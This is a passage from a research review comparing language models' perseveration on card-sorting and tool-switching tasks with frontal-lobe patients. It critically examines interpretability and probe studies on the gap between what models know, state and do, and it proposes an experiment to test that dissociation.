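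Kawada and Kellis then used the Jacobian lens to look for the state that determines whether a model adopts a proposed answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B 60 arithmetic problems each, along with proposed wrong answers, and split the activations at the point of decision into a J-space part and the rest. They replaced each part with its counterpart from a run in which the model had not adopted the proposal. The table gives the number of problems out of 60.

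| What they replaced | Llama adopted the wrong answer | Llama called it correct before answering | Llama called it correct after answering | Qwen adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 58 | 29 | 25 |
| The whole activation | 0 | 58 | 0 | 13 |
| The J-space part | 28 | 58 | 29 | 25 |
| Everything except the J-space part | 0 | 58 | 0 | 15 |

The J-space part did not affect either model's choices, while the rest had nearly the same effect as the whole activation. Llama's verdict before answering stayed the same throughout, and its verdict afterwards followed whatever answer it had given. Kawada and Kellis conclude that the internal state behind the verdict a model reports can be entirely separate from the one that decides its answer.

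The verdicts before answering are weak support for this. Llama labeled 58 of the 60 wrong answers correct, so its verdict hardly distinguished the answers it would adopt from those it wouldn't. A nearly constant verdict can't track a changing decision, even if the same pathway produces both. And if Llama gave this verdict before the position where Kawada and Kellis made the replacement, the replacement could not have affected the verdict. The later verdicts are more informative. They suggest that Llama judged the proposal by the answer it had already given, so its explanation followed its choice instead of guiding it.

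The failure of the J-space swap seems to contradict the results with spiders and ants, but the swap tasks involved numbers, which the lens may represent badly. Adopting a proposed answer may also be an automatic kind of copying, which the workspace account would place outside the J-space. However, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't depend on the J-space, and they admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend on it. Without an independent measure, the workspace account, like the graded-strength account, can explain any result after the fact.

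The separation also depends on using the Jacobian lens. Kawada and Kellis described the same Llama activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained interpretability tool that breaks an activation into recognizable features. Replacing the 25 strongest features at each layer produced 75 percent of the full effect. The autoencoder therefore captured much of the deciding information that the lens missed.

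### Decodable, stated and applied knowledge

Researchers often say that a model "knows" something if they can recover it from the model's activations. They usually do this by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model can state it or that it affects what the model does.

The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, so a model could reject 138 by checking only the last digit, but 137 would pass that check. Kawada and Kellis used a probe on models' activations to distinguish proposed answers that pass such a check from those that fail. The probe scored 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B, where chance was about 0.47, and 0.75 on Gemma-4-E4B. Shifting Gemma's activations along the corresponding direction raised the share of proposed answers it accepted from 37 to 53 percent. A similar shift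 had no clear effect on Llama, which made no apparent use of the information even though it was at least as easy to find there as in Gemma.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger gap in medicine. They gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. By their count, the model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 percent. A probe trained on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues describe the 53-point difference as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

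The two percentages measure different things. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. It doesn't measure the share of hazards the probe would flag at a given threshold. The model also raised false alarms on 15.6 percent of the harmless cases, so a fair comparison would use the share of hazards the probe catches at the same false-alarm rate. The count of 65 is probably too low, because it relied on a list of keywords that missed some recommendations, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. With a better method, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9 percent.

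The probe may also have learned to recognize who wrote a case. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patient records. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ≈ 0.83,

without knowing anything about medicine. This doesn't account for the full 98.2 percent, but it could account for a good deal of it. The probe's AUROC was never lower than 95.4 percent at any of the model's 28 layers, and it would be odd if the model had nearly finished assessing the danger in the first few. Differences in style are a more likely source of such early success.

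Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model act on this information. They trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but strengthening the 20 most relevant ones changed none of the model's detections. They had more success adding a vector that separated the hazards the model had caught from those it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. They didn't test a random vector at that strength, but at half the strength their vector did clearly better than a random one. Some of what distinguished caught hazards from missed ones could therefore influence the model's answers.

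None of this tests whether the model could have reported the hazards that the probe detected. The probe learned what counts as a hazard from physicians' labels, which the model did not have. Basu and colleagues would have needed to ask the model whether each case was dangerous, separately from asking what the patient should do. Without that question, a missed hazard could mean that the model recognized the danger and failed to act on it, or that its activations contained information that only the probe had learned to connect with danger.

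## How far the models resemble card-sorting patients

Researchers have given language models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, so their results can be compared directly with those of frontal patients. Some found that models did far worse than healthy people, while others found that they did as well or better. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model reasons before it chooses a card.

### Sorting with and without reasoning

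*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested card sorting in six openly available models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. The prompts described the cards in words and asked only for the number of the matching reference card. Each model sorted 102 cards under 30 versions of the prompt, and the rule changed every 10 to 15 cards. The models got 27 to 44 percent of the cards right, compared with about 77 percent for healthy adults in an earlier study. Their accuracy didn't rise as they saw more cards under the new rule, and their perseverative errors didn't fall.

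These errors made up 31 to 50 percent of all answers. Given the order of the rules, a model that always sorted by the same feature would make them on at most about a third of the cards, and five of the six models exceeded that. So most of the models seem to have been biased toward the previous rule in particular, as the patients were.

The prompts may have made the task harder than necessary. Only one of the three wordings says that the rule can change, although all three tell the model to try something else after a wrong answer. In the original wording, the example meant to show sorting by number puts two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is sorting by shape.

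Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, compared models' immediate answers with their answers after reasoning. They used 64 cards and changed the rule after ten correct cards in a row. The table gives the average number of categories each model completed over ten runs. Thirty healthy people averaged 4.73.

| Condition | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
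|---|---|---|---|
| Images, immediate answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Text, immediate answer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Images, reasoning first | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Text, reasoning first | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

When the models answered the text version immediately, they got 37 to 39 percent of cards right, as calculated from their error counts. This is within the range that de Langis and colleagues found earlier. With reasoning, the same models got 84 to 87 percent right, and people got about 85 percent.

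In the text version without reasoning, the models averaged 10 to 16 perseverative errors and 23 to 30 errors of other kinds. These averages can understate perseveration, because a model can't perseverate until it has found a first rule, and the models completed a category in only three to five of their ten runs. If all the perseverative errors came from those runs, the models made them on 56 to 74 percent of the cards after the first category. The highest possible figure is about 75 percent, because one card in four fits both rules. GPT-4o reached 74 percent, so it seems to have kept its first rule almost to the end whenever it found one. It found one in only three runs, but its behavior in them is very close to what Milner saw in her patients.

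de Langis and colleagues left out reasoning on purpose. They argue that people have to respond too quickly in these tests to deliberate, so a model that reasons has an unfair advantage. This may be true of the timed version behind their human figures. The usual clinical test has no time limit, though, so patients who fail it have had the chance to think.

Hao and colleagues normally told the models that the rule would never combine two features. When they removed this sentence from the prompt, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6, while Claude's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. They got similar results when they replaced the cards with descriptions of alien planetary systems, so the models probably weren't just reproducing what they had learned about a famous test.

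### Errors that a perfect player would make

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave five models and 120 people 64 cards each to sort. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted more cards correctly than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. Each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their outcomes. That record may have helped, since three of these models did badly in Hao and colleagues' tests when they answered immediately.

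The four better models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people showed the opposite pattern. A perfect player would show the same pattern as the models, so it isn't enough to show that they resemble frontal patients. The rule changes without warning, so the player follows the old rule and gets the next card wrong. Two rules then remain, and the player tries the wrong one first half the time. If each rule gives a different answer on every card, a perfect player makes on average two perseverative errors for every other error. The models resemble the patients only when they keep following the old rule after feedback has ruled it out.

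Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, left out the unavoidable error by counting how often a model uses a rule that feedback has already ruled out since the last rule change. They tested ten models, all with reasoning, on an easy version with the usual three features and a hard version that added the card's background colour. The rule changed after five correct cards in a row.

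A model's score for each rule is five divided by the number of cards it needed to complete the rule, or zero if it never did. One error followed by five correct cards gives 0.83, so even excellent players score well below 1. The table gives average scores for some of the models and for 11 people who had to remember the earlier cards.

| | Text, three features | Text, four features | Images, three features | Images, four features |
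|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The models always had the earlier cards in their prompt. When people could see the earlier cards too, people's scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.86, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were still at about that level. Grok switched rules easily when it read descriptions of the cards, so its low score with images probably came from misreading them rather than from inflexibility.

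GLM-4.5V, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may resemble the patients more closely. In the text version with four features, it found the first rule in about seven cards, as quickly as GPT-5, and made no errors after getting three cards in a row right under a rule. Yet it used an excluded rule 68 percent of the time, up from 2 percent with three features, and completed an average of only three of the eight rules. Qwen3-VL-235B also returned to excluded rules often, 73 percent of the time in the easy text version, but it also failed to keep to rules it had already found, so its difficulty seems more general. There were only three runs of each version, and GLM-4.5V's scores varied a good deal.

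GLM-4.5V perseverated even though it reasoned before each card. Haznitrama and colleagues also tried automatic notes that listed the feature behind each recent choice and whether that choice was correct. Scores on the image versions tended to rise, but even in the harder one the gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Haznitrama and colleagues also varied ambiguity by including cards that match a reference card on more than one feature. The feedback "correct" is less informative on these cards, but "incorrect" excludes several rules at once. In one transcript, a model wrongly matched a card with two red triangles to one with two green triangles. This excluded number and shape, and the model correctly concluded that the rule might be colour. They don't give separate scores for the ambiguous versions, so the effect of ambiguity on perseveration is unknown.

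### Switching tools instead of cards

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, turned card sorting into a choice of software tools. An agent had to do scheduling tasks with three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked at a time. The working group could change without warning, and the agent had to discover this from failed calls. Ye also ran a control, missing from the card-sorting studies, in which the working group stayed the same. It shows how many errors agents make even without a change.

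After the working group changed to one that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made no calls to the working group on 57 percent of turns, compared with 19 percent in the control. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 34 and 6 percent. GPT-5.5 scored poorly on Ye's main measure, which is based on the share of calls that go to the working group, but mostly because it called several groups at once. It still completed 87 percent of the tasks after the change.

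In another condition, Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini from 0.25 to 0.32. MiMo and Gemini resemble the frontal patients who learned the three sorting rules and still sorted badly. But Ye didn't ask the models to repeat the instruction or say which group was working, so it's unclear whether they could state what they were supposed to do.

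Card sorting also tests only one kind of change, in which a new feature becomes relevant. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested agents in environments where the relevant factors could change and a factor's effect could reverse. Agents identified the new factors but missed the reversal in 17.7 percent of episodes, and detected the reversal but missed the new factors in 4.1 percent. Reversals may be harder simply because the agent has to get the direction right both before and after the change. Still, brain damage in monkeys can disrupt the ability to adapt to one kind of change and spare the other, so a model that sorts cards well may not adapt as well to other kinds of change.

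### Whether the models could name the current rule

None of these studies compares the rule a model names with the card it then chooses, so none directly tests the patients' dissociation. De Langis and colleagues accepted only a number as the model's answer. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gave a computerized version of the test to Centaur, a model meant to simulate participants in psychology experiments, and asked it only for a card.

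Hao and colleagues came closest to testing whether models state the correct rule but sort by another. In the reasoning condition, they told the models to state their hypotheses about the current rule and justify each choice, but they scored only the choices. Their transcripts could provide a first test. A model that wrote "the rule is now shape" and then sorted by colour would be doing what the patients reportedly did. Most of the choices were correct, so there may be few such cases. GLM-4.5V's reasoning in the hard text version would be a better place to look.

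Even then, a match between the stated rule and the applied one would be weak evidence about separate pathways, because a model that has just written down a rule can use its own text as an instruction, as with the "wudsy" objects. A mismatch would be more informative if the model had settled on the rule it named and wasn't just considering it.

Hao and colleagues also asked the models to role-play someone with impaired frontal functions. When Claude pretended to have trouble keeping its goal in mind, its perseverative errors rose from 6.3 to 12.5. When Gemini pretended to have poor inhibition, its perseverative errors fell slightly, but its other errors rose from 3.5 to 20.1. These results are poor evidence that models and brains fail for the same reasons, because the models may have been acting out descriptions of patients from their training text. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the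 performances may reflect stereotypes.

### Patients and models compared

The table compares the frontal patients with the models, using evidence from other tasks where the card-sorting studies have none.

| | Frontal patients | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rival rule | Usually recent success with the old rule, though some patients settle on a wrong rule at the start | Recent success in card sorting; in other tasks, probably habits from training |
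| Earlier ability | Milner's patients scored much better before surgery | No earlier healthy state, but some models succeed on an easier version or when they reason first |
| Awareness of errors | Some reportedly say "wrong" as they sort; Luria's patient thought she had tapped correctly | GPT-4o rejected its own rhyme in a separate query; the card-sorting studies didn't check |
| Effect of stating the rule first | Hearing the possible rules didn't bring most frontal patients up to normal | Reasoning first usually helps a great deal, but GLM-4.5V still perseverated |
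| Damage | Yes | None |

The rival rule has a similar source in patients and models, but sorting cards changes a patient's brain and leaves a model's weights unchanged. The model's only record of its earlier success is the text of the conversation. An experimenter can delete that text but cannot erase the earlier round from a patient's brain. If a model stops sorting by colour once the colour round is gone from its prompt, the habit came from recent cards. If it continues, the preference probably came from training.

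The clearest difference in behaviour is that Hao's models improved when they wrote out their reasoning, from completing almost no categories to nearly five, whereas the patients reportedly kept missorting even while they named the right rule. The two cases aren't quite parallel, because hearing a list of possible rules is less useful than working out which one is correct. But writing out the reasoning shouldn't have helped so much if words had as little influence on a model's choices as they seemed to have on those patients' movements.

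Unlike the patients, the models have no damage to a system that once worked properly, but perseveration does not require such damage. Healthy three-year-olds also perseverate, and in this respect the models resemble the children more than the patients.

### An experiment to test the likeness

A version of the three-year-olds' sorting game could test whether language models share the patients' dissociation. The model would first sort cards by colour, using the reference cards from the standard Wisconsin test. The experimenter would then tell it to sort by shape instead. The model would have to move each card by calling a tool, without writing any reasoning first.

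After every card, the experimenter would ask about the rule in two forms:

- **Without conflict:** "Where do crosses go now?" The answer is the three yellow crosses, and nothing in the question suggests another card.
- **With conflict:** "Where do two red crosses go now?" The answer is the same, but "red" suggests the red triangle, as it does when the model has to move that card.

"What is the rule now?" would be a weaker question, since the model could copy the answer from the announcement. The model would answer each question in a sentence, as if explaining the game to a new player. A language model otherwise does everything in words, so the tool call has to provide the difference between speaking and acting.

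The experimenter would ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation and then continue the original, so the questions could not remind the model of the rule or affect its later choices. Asking a patient about the rule, however, may change how the patient sorts the remaining cards.

The experimenter would also vary how many times the model had been told "correct" for sorting by colour, for example 2, 10 or 40. De Langis and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so the first round should always have 40 cards. Any remaining cards in that round could be ones like two yellow crosses, which go with the three yellow crosses under both rules and so wouldn't favour colour over shape.

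The earlier example with a single rule of varying strength can give rough predictions, using made-up numbers. Suppose the new rule has an average strength of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the question without conflict needs a strength of 0.3. Moving a card with conflicting features needs 0.35 after 2 cards that favoured colour, 0.5 after 10 and 0.65 after 40. The graded-strength account predicts that the question with conflict needs the same strength as the move, while the separate-systems account predicts that it stays as easy as the question without conflict.

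| Cards that favoured colour | Correct moves, both accounts | Correct without conflict, both accounts | Correct with conflict, separate systems | Correct with conflict, graded strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 40 | 7% | 98% | 98% | 7% |

Only the question with conflict distinguishes the accounts. With 200 conversations in each condition, the standard error of each percentage would be at most 3.5 points, which is small compared with the predicted differences after 10 or 40 cards.

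The results might fall in between, where the conflict question gets harder but less so than the move. A defender of graded strength could then say that answering the question needs less strength than moving the card. To help test this explanation, the experimenter should first compare the two tasks when shape is the only rule the model has used. If the model does equally well on both, a gap that appears only after the colour round would count against the idea that a single weak rule explains both results. A run in which the rule never changes would also show how many errors come from the tool or the wording.

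The copied conversations are identical up to the question or the move, so a single rule should have the same strength in each copy. If the graded-strength account is right, the model should therefore tend to fail the conflict question on the same cards that it moves wrongly. If the model reliably moved cards by shape but couldn't say where crosses go, neither a single weak rule nor a simple habit of sorting by colour would explain the result.

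GPT-5 would probably make too few errors to be informative. GLM-4.5V would be a natural first choice, if it still perseverates when it can't reason and the experimenter tells it the rule. Its weights are public, so if its answers didn't match its moves, researchers could also investigate the mismatch by changing its activations.
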